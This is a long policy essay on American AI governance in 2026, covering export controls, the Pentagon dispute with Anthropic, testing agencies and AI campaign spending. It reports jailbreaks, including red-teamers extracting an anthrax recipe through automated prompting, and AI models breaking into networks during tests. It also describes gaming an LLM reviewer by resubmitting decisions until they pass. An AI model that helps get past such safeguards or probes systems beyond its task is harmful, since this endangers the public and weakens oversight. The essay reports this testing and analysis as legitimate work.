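Export controls normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. On June 12, the department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a related model that was more widely available. According to Lau and colleagues, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly warned the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models, but Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" didn't justify withdrawing them. Once the controls applied, Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't block only foreign users and its own foreign employees in real time.

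White House officials first said Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. On June 26, the department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. The public gained at least that improvement, though Anthropic might have made it anyway.

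The controls also hurt people outside the dispute. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued the government because its developers in Canada had lost access. Four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. If the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as seems likely, courts had little power to review its decision, because that law exempts most such decisions from the usual challenges to agency action.

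### A launch that waited for clearance

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone. On June 26, it instead released the model to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Sam Altman told users that this was "bad news" and that the government had requested it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements. It adds that in early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order required, and declined to publish it.

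Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, complained in June that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had its own reasons to oppose delays, but he was not a partisan opponent of the president.

### An accord without penalties

The administration's next step was public. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

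1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

The accord originally had no dates and still has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

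On December 3, the companies agreed to a timetable, detailed in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have board committees review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

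Publicly traded American companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. But the law requires those audits, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the auditors, with the power to fine or bar them. The accord does not stop an AI company from replacing a safety auditor whose findings it dislikes.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's longest dispute with an AI company began earlier, over military use of Anthropic's Claude. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

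The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of what followed. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

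Hegseth's public reason was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Under Secretary Emil Michael added in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for any exception to the two restrictions. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in more measured language in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. He argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the military shouldn't have to accept.

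This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can replace a president but not a supplier. But what is lawful depends on what Congress has considered. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Because Congress had set no specific limits, a company and a department argued about them in a contract negotiation.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government had documented its reasons in a single four-page memo, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier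 than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic depended on "trust".

Lin found it inconsistent to threaten a company with a law meant for essential suppliers and then call that company a danger. That part of her reasoning is open to doubt, since a supplier can be both indispensable and untrustworthy. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which is harder to explain.

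The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic can't alter a model once the military has installed it, but the military will want newer versions. Lin had noted that the department tests each version before using it. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao were more willing than Lin to accept that distrust of the supplier was enough.

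The war with Iran probably mattered too. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the appeals court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive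 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

In June, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy by signing a memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. But Lau and colleagues report that the National Security Agency kept access to Mythos under a waiver.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

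The Center for American Progress argues that the United States now licenses frontier models without a law that allows it. A licensing authority sets the standard a product must meet and decides when the public may have it. The administration did both in the summer of 2026, and it also helped decide who got early access. The think tank considers the system voluntary in name only, because OpenAI agreed to a limited launch two weeks after the government took Anthropic's models away from the public.

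Comparing the two cases with an ordinary licensing system, the approval of new drugs, shows how far the argument holds.

| | New drug | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of authority** | A law written for drugs | Export control powers | A request |
| **Standard for release** | Published | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| **Delay** | About 10 months (the FDA's usual target) | 18 days | 12 days |
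| **Company's way to object** | Appeal within the agency, then the courts | Negotiation, or a difficult lawsuit | Refuse, and risk an order |

Officials controlled both releases, which is a licensing authority's main job, and they did it far faster than the FDA does. But two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system. OpenAI may also have agreed for reasons other than fear, such as wanting good relations with a large customer or sharing some of the government's worries about hacking. Outsiders might not know whether later models have gone through the same process, because the June order provides for confidentiality.

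The think tank accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another president might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy, and to any president holding this power alone. Amodei takes a fairly similar position: he wants any process for blocking models to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The case for acting in weeks

The administration justifies its actions on security grounds. According to the June order, advanced AI strengthens the country but raises new security concerns that require agencies to act together. Officials also needed to move quickly, because a hearing months later would come too late to address a jailbreak that already works. The Commerce Department imposed its controls 66 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, whereas Congress took 11 months to pass even the popular TAKE IT DOWN Act.

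A legislature could not have acted case by case at that speed, but it could have granted the power in advance. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in the United States three days later, using emergency powers Congress had given it long before. The agency published its order and reasons, and airlines could have challenged the order in court. Congress could similarly let officials suspend an AI model for a fixed period, provided that they disclose the decision and a court can review it. The Center for American Progress wants something like this, but the first bills for such powers have so far stalled in the Senate.

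Acting quickly also didn't protect the public from every risk. The June measures applied to the release of models, but the summer's break-ins by AI models happened during companies' own tests. The September accord addresses that gap, though only as a promise.

A new president can also easily reverse decisions that rest on a predecessor's authority. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and his June memorandum replaced Biden's rules on AI in national security, which had centred on civil rights and privacy. A company that starts training a model under one president may release it under another who makes quite different demands.

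### How secrecy hides favour and retaliation

When a legislature leaves a question open, the decision tends to pass to officials who may not have to publish their criteria. Without published criteria, outsiders have trouble telling an honest decision from one motivated by a grudge, even if most officials act honestly. In June, for example, Anthropic received an order while it was already fighting the administration in court, whereas OpenAI, which had recently signed a Pentagon contract, received a request.

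That looks like retaliation, but there are innocent explanations. Fable was already public and had a known jailbreak, and Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw it before the department imposed any controls. OpenAI agreed when officials asked. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the standard officials applied and each model's test results, but the test is classified and the framework is unpublished. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the export controls were retaliation, but nobody has proved it.

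The Pentagon case is different because Congress had written a procedure for excluding suppliers. Hegseth had to sign a written determination, consult other officials, consider less drastic measures and notify Congress. The department conceded that it had made procedural errors. Those requirements and the lawsuit produced the memo and emails that Lin used to find retaliation, and they gave both courts a record to examine. Lin's finding may be overturned, because the appeals court held that Hegseth had broken neither the other supply chain law nor the Constitution.

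The think tank's worst fears are that officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the Democrats, or hold back a company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. It offers no evidence that any of this has happened. A company or party that officials had treated unfairly could compare its case with others and sue if the standard were published, but under a confidential framework it might never learn that anyone else had received better terms.

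## Do public agencies have the knowledge, money and independence?

A public agency usually has to carry out decisions about AI, whoever makes them. It needs money to hire staff who understand the models, access to the models, and the legal power to act on what it finds. It also needs enough independence to report findings its political superiors would rather not hear. No agency that deals with frontier AI clearly has all of these.

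### Four agencies compared

Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, which probably covers several years.

The American equivalent is a testing centre in the Commerce Department that has changed its name twice. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, and The New York Times gives the same figure for 2026. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, so its budget has hardly grown while the models have improved greatly.

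The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, though some of its units promote AI rather than regulate it. The table compares these bodies with the US Food and Drug Administration, an established regulator.

| Agency | Staff or budget | Access before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 100 staff, £360 million in total | Voluntary | None |
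| US testing centre | About $10 million a year | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | Can demand information and test models | Can restrict a model or have it withdrawn |
| FDA (drugs only) | $2.1 billion a year | Companies must submit their evidence | No sale without approval |

Kornbluh uses the FDA figure to show how little the United States spends on testing AI. The 210-to-1 ratio exaggerates the shortage, because the FDA oversees thousands of medicines and the factories that make them, while only a few companies release frontier models. The National Security Agency and other American agencies also test AI.

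But the FDA would have an advantage even if it had fewer products to oversee. Drug companies must show at their own expense that a medicine is safe and effective, so the agency mostly checks evidence rather than producing it. The companies also pay fees that cover about two-thirds of the cost of the agency's drug programme. The fee for an application to sell a new drug is usually more than $4 million, so three applications bring in more than the AI centre's yearly budget.

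The draft Great American AI Act would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios. That would solve much of its funding problem, but its standards would still be voluntary.

### What a capable agency can find out

The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one session in May 2026, four of its experts sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problems.

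When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. The institute published its findings six days later. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The staff then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

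By December, two OpenAI models could break into the hardest of these, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

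The test shows how much AI's hacking ability improved in eight months, and it gives ministers a measurement that doesn't come from a company selling the product. It doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use the model to break into a real company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a September statement to Parliament, cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well above that trend.

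Testing can show that a model is dangerous but can't yet show that one is safe. In November, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The FDA can demand a clinical trial because researchers largely agree on what a trial proves. An AI regulator with the FDA's budget and powers would still have to work out what evidence to ask for.

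### What the British institute cannot compel

The institute depends on companies' goodwill. It has no legal power to make them share a model, and it receives no information about how they train their best models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The administration reversed its request 17 days later, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interprets as a softer stance on international safety work. The next day, the British government announced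 that the institute was testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the American government (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

A committee of MPs wants Parliament to put this access into law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI law, including no power to halt a release, no compulsory reporting of incidents and too little protection for whistleblowers. It notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

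A British law would help, but it might not have prevented the September interruption. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Britain can mainly threaten to keep their products out of its market. An American company would probably accept losing that market if its own government told it to withhold a model. Companies may also speak less freely to testers who can block their products. That risk seems worth taking for the most dangerous models, because the public gains little from a company's openness with testers if the company can ignore what they find.

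### Who can overrule or fire the regulators

The Supreme Court has weakened American agencies twice since 2024. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. The law allowed the agency to require observers but was unclear about who should pay. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Court ended that practice by six votes to three, so judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

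If Congress required companies to test "dangerous" models, an agency might decide that this covered any model able to break into a hospital's network. Before the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, a court would have upheld that definition if it was reasonable. Now a judge who thinks "dangerous" means something narrower can reject it. When the Court heard the case, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as her example of a subject on which Congress can't foresee every question and would want experts to fill the gaps. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion to define a term when it writes a law. *Loper Bright* therefore limits agencies most when they have to stretch an old law to cover AI, as they must if Congress passes nothing new.

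On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled, again by six votes to three, that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, and that members of dozens of similar commissions are probably no longer protected from such dismissal either. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The ruling can also be defended on democratic grounds, since voters can replace a president but not a commissioner. In a separate decision that day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenters asked why only agencies that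 influence monetary policy should be exempt.

The ruling changes little for the AI testing centre, which belongs to a department the president already controls. The president can also fire the head of the FDA at will. Britain's institute is part of a government department, and the EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which is trying to make European AI more competitive. None of the four has much legal protection from the politicians above it. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. He said the numbers were rigged but offered no evidence. The head of an AI testing centre might expect to be fired too after failing a model the president wanted released.

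The Court's decision matters more for agencies that don't exist yet. Kornbluh wants an expert AI agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own source of funding, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A president could now probably fire the new agency's leaders at will. Separate funding wouldn't help much if the president's appointee didn't want to spend it. The consumer bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request any, saying the bureau already had more than it needed.

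Congress could instead restrict how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. Either rule would make it harder for a president to take over the agency, but also harder for the agency to act quickly. Kornbluh's proposals to set fixed duties and let citizens sue to enforce them avoid that problem because they don't depend on who runs the agency. But courts can enforce specific duties more easily, and specific rules about AI go out of date quickly.

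### Whether procedure or money is the problem

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America and was a deputy chief technology officer under President Obama, argues in *Recoding America* (2023) that accumulated procedure often limits what governments can deliver more than lack of money does.

One of her examples is the software that controls GPS satellites. Contractors had to include a component called an enterprise service bus, which made the system slower and more complicated, because everyone believed a 1996 law required it. The law only told agencies to plan their technology better. Guidance written under it recommended such components, and officials at each level below made the recommendation stricter until it became a requirement.

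Pahlka also helped California deal with a backlog of unemployment claims in 2020. The rules were so complicated that an employee who had worked there for 17 years still described himself as the new guy. The state hired thousands more people, but this slowed the work down because the few employees who understood the rules had to stop and help the new hires.

The British institute's recruitment partly supports her view. The AI Security Institute advertised a job, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, at up to £145,000, outside the civil service's usual pay framework for technical staff. Nearly half of that is a special allowance on top of a £74,605 base salary. Without the exemption, the institute would have had much more trouble hiring people from AI companies, some of whom gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join.

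But the exemption would have been useless without enough money. If the American centre paid everyone the British institute's top salary of about $195,000, its budget would cover about 50 people, with nothing left for computing, pensions or offices. Pahlka's argument is more convincing for large agencies that process benefits, taxes or licences than for a testing centre that has never had much money. She doesn't want to abolish procedure, and some of it exists to prevent illegal schemes such as Australia's Robodebt.

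### How Robodebt went wrong

Robodebt's averaging of annual income was simple arithmetic, not AI. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in six months, loses his job, and correctly claims A$550 a fortnight for the next 13 fortnights, while he has no income. The system spreads his earnings over the whole year, so it counts A$1,000 as his income in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the system calculates that he should have received only A$100 a fortnight. It then bills him for 13 times A$450, or A$5,850, which he does not owe.

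Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between tax records and benefit claims as a reason to investigate, and they often asked the employer for payslips. That limited them to around 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove the calculation was wrong, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years before.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each, and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. The scheme was meant to save more than a billion dollars. Instead, the government had to return the money it had collected, on top of the cost of running the scheme. It also agreed to pay A$587 million in compensation, with A$112 million in a first settlement and another A$475 million in 2025.

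People in government knew about the legal problem from the beginning. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income, but the proposal ministers approved a few months later said no new legislation was needed. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that such debts were unlawful. An appeal might have produced a binding judgment, but the government did not appeal or change the scheme. Carney's decisions were not public, so other recipients couldn't use them. In 2018, an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and officials left that advice in draft.

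The government already had lawyers who understood the problem, but managers could ignore them, so hiring more experts would not have fixed this. Publishing the lawyers' advice, or requiring a minister to answer it, would probably have helped more. AI agencies could fail in the same way if their testers' warnings stay confidential.

### When a later government inherits the system

The natural response to Robodebt is to make automated decisions easier to check, with fixed criteria, written reasons and complete records. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that these measures can backfire if a government that wants to weaken democracy later takes over the system.

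Suppose a leader wants to use a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the leader must persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and some will refuse or talk to journalists. If the agency reviews cases with a language model, the leader's staff can rewrite and resubmit a decision until the system stops flagging it. Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what triggers scrutiny the "alignment surface". Clear and stable criteria help outsiders monitor this boundary but also help insiders learn where it is.

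The risk depends on how many kinds of decision the system handles, how many attempts insiders can make at each, and how likely an attempt is to work. An attempt works if it passes review, weakens a check on the government and lasts long enough to matter. If insiders make *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

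| System | Kinds of decision | Attempts at each | Chance that one attempt works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 10 | 0.5% | 22% |
| Large | 20 | 10 | 0.5% | 63% |
| Large, with more predictable criteria | 20 | 10 | 1% | 87% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards | 20 | 2 | 0.5% | 18% |

The safeguards in the last row limit how often officials can resubmit a decision and help courts reverse abuses sooner. Peterson also recommends separating the people who evaluate decisions from those who carry them out, so that insiders can't easily turn feedback from a review into a plan.

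Standard procedures also prevent open lawbreaking, so adding more of them can first lower the overall risk of abuse and then raise it. Suppose an agency with few written procedures has a 40% chance of failing to stop open abuse and a 5% chance of failing to stop disguised abuse. The chance that it fails to stop at least one is 43%. A first round of reforms adds procedures that cut the risk of open abuse to 10% but raise the risk of disguised abuse to 8%, so the combined risk falls to 17%. A second round cuts the risk of open abuse only to 7% and raises the risk of disguised abuse to 15%, so the combined risk rises to 21%. Peterson proves that under his assumptions, including diminishing returns from each reform, this reversal can happen at most once.

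A shortage of staff makes the problem worse. If an agency automates a million cases and sends 10% of them to a person, it needs enough reviewers for 100,000. If its staff can review only 50,000, it must automate fewer cases or write stricter criteria that leave fewer cases in doubt. An agency under pressure to save money will tend to write stricter criteria, and later governments may find the system hard to undo.

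Peterson's paper is a mathematical argument and doesn't measure any real agency. Its conclusion depends on the assumption that predictable criteria help insiders more and more as a system grows. The formula also treats attempts to get past review as independent, though one court ruling might block many similar tricks. Robodebt lasted for years without anyone needing to probe a review system, because the government kept using a method its own lawyers had questioned. Better records would clearly have helped an agency like that. Peterson's warning applies more to governments that already keep good records and are automating thousands of decisions. They can reduce the danger by giving courts and auditors full access to those records and limiting how many times their own officials can test a decision against the system.

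## Can industry money decide the rules?

Public agencies enforce rules that other people write, and AI companies spend heavily to influence those people. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count such influence as regulatory capture only if it leads to a policy that goes against the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good law doesn't qualify.

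Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, such as telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, came up in 15 interviews. Lobbying came up in 13, and nine experts mentioned companies withholding technical information or releasing it selectively. Only four named donations as an important channel of influence at the time. The experts disagreed about how much it mattered that officials go on to work for AI companies.

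Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy by the time they were interviewed. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three interviews covered companies using rules against competitors, which was Stigler's concern.

Campaign spending has grown enormously since those interviews. It is also the easiest channel of influence to study, because super PACs have to report what they spend. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

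### Two networks with opposite aims

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

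Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation raised vast sums (WYSU, 2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. AI money was therefore on both sides, although the side that wants less regulation started with more.

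Voters could easily miss all this. The groups have generic names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC (Texas Tribune, 2026). Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that most of the more than 175 industry ads researchers had collected by August didn't discuss AI. A win for a candidate backed by these groups is therefore weak evidence of what voters want done about AI.

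The same newspaper puts AI industry spending on state races at more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google. That is less than the federal total, but each dollar may matter more because states have so far written the American laws on frontier models.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Sledge calculates that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Sataua's figures for that race are slightly higher, with about $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and $15 million from Public First for him.

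Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it's hard to credit its spending, because the opposing network spent nearly twice as much and lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the industry's opponents lost a well-known legislator but kept a vote for regulation.

Other legislators may still conclude that sponsoring an AI law could lead to $8 million of advertising against them, though some won't. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign and won in June, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports.

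### The November results

Crypto and AI groups together spent about $250 million on the midterms. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the vote, and the sides these groups backed had lost nine of them. They have since lost two of the four races that were still open, bringing the total to eleven losses in fourteen races. Bill Huizenga, whom crypto groups supported, lost in Michigan, and Aaron Flint, whom Leading the Future supported, conceded in Montana.

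Most of this was crypto money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts crypto's share of the $250 million at $170 million, which leaves about $79 million for AI. The two partly overlap, because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funds both Leading the Future and Fairshake, the main crypto network (Duong, 2026). But White labels each sum, so we can separate the crypto and AI money behind the first nine losses.

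| Race | Crypto money on the losing side | AI money on the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $64 million | – |
| South Carolina Senate | – | $4.1 million |
| Wisconsin's 1st District | $1.9 million | – |
| Michigan Senate | $0.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Texas Senate | $1.4 million | – |
| Alabama's 2nd District | $0.2 million | $1.0 million |
| Iowa Senate | $0.7 million | $0.2 million |
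| Maine Senate | – | $0.8 million |
| Kansas Senate | – | $0.1 million |
| **Total** | **about $69 million** | **about $7 million** |

AI groups supplied about a tenth of the money spent on the losing side, and the Ohio race accounts for most of the rest. The AI industry mostly stayed out of competitive races. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

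Groups spending "AI money" also lost to each other. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First the Republican, so one of them had to lose. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost his seat, a result Leading the Future probably didn't want.

All nine losing candidates in the table were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. The advertising may have helped each of them a little, but not enough to win. Experiments are a better guide to its effect. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They did find effects in some primaries, where voters can't use party to choose between candidates.

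Crypto's record fits that pattern. White found that Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, but that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto groups spent in competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners. In Texas, a crypto group spent nearly $5 million helping Christian Menefee unseat the veteran Democrat Al Green, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). Primary wins matter a lot in safe seats, where the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress.

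Leading the Future's primary record looks even better. A July CNBC report, reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office, says 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had already won and two had yet to face voters. But super PACs often give to candidates who are going to win anyway, which White thinks they do to reward loyalty and improve their win rates. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

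### Data centres and public opinion

The AI groups' most expensive loss in November was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win.

Much of that anger is about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Someone who votes against a data centre down the road may have no opinion about testing frontier models. Still, the anger means a candidate might prefer to do without an AI company's support, and in October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

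In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that 58% worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried it would go too far. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in Britain in which 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. All of these surveys predate the security incidents of summer 2026. Their questions were also about rules in general, and people who want rules can still disagree about what a bill should say.

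### Whose preferences become law

Broad support often fails to produce a law. The best-known study of why is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each one, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th income percentile, noted which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

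Support from middle-income people, taken alone, predicted whether a proposal passed, but this effect fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. Proposals passed about 45% of the time when four in five affluent Americans favoured them, compared with 18% when only one in five did.

Critics reanalysed the same data. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the middle and the affluent disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of those, or about 98 to the middle's 87, a gap that chance could easily produce. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of the middle because the two groups' opinions are so similar.

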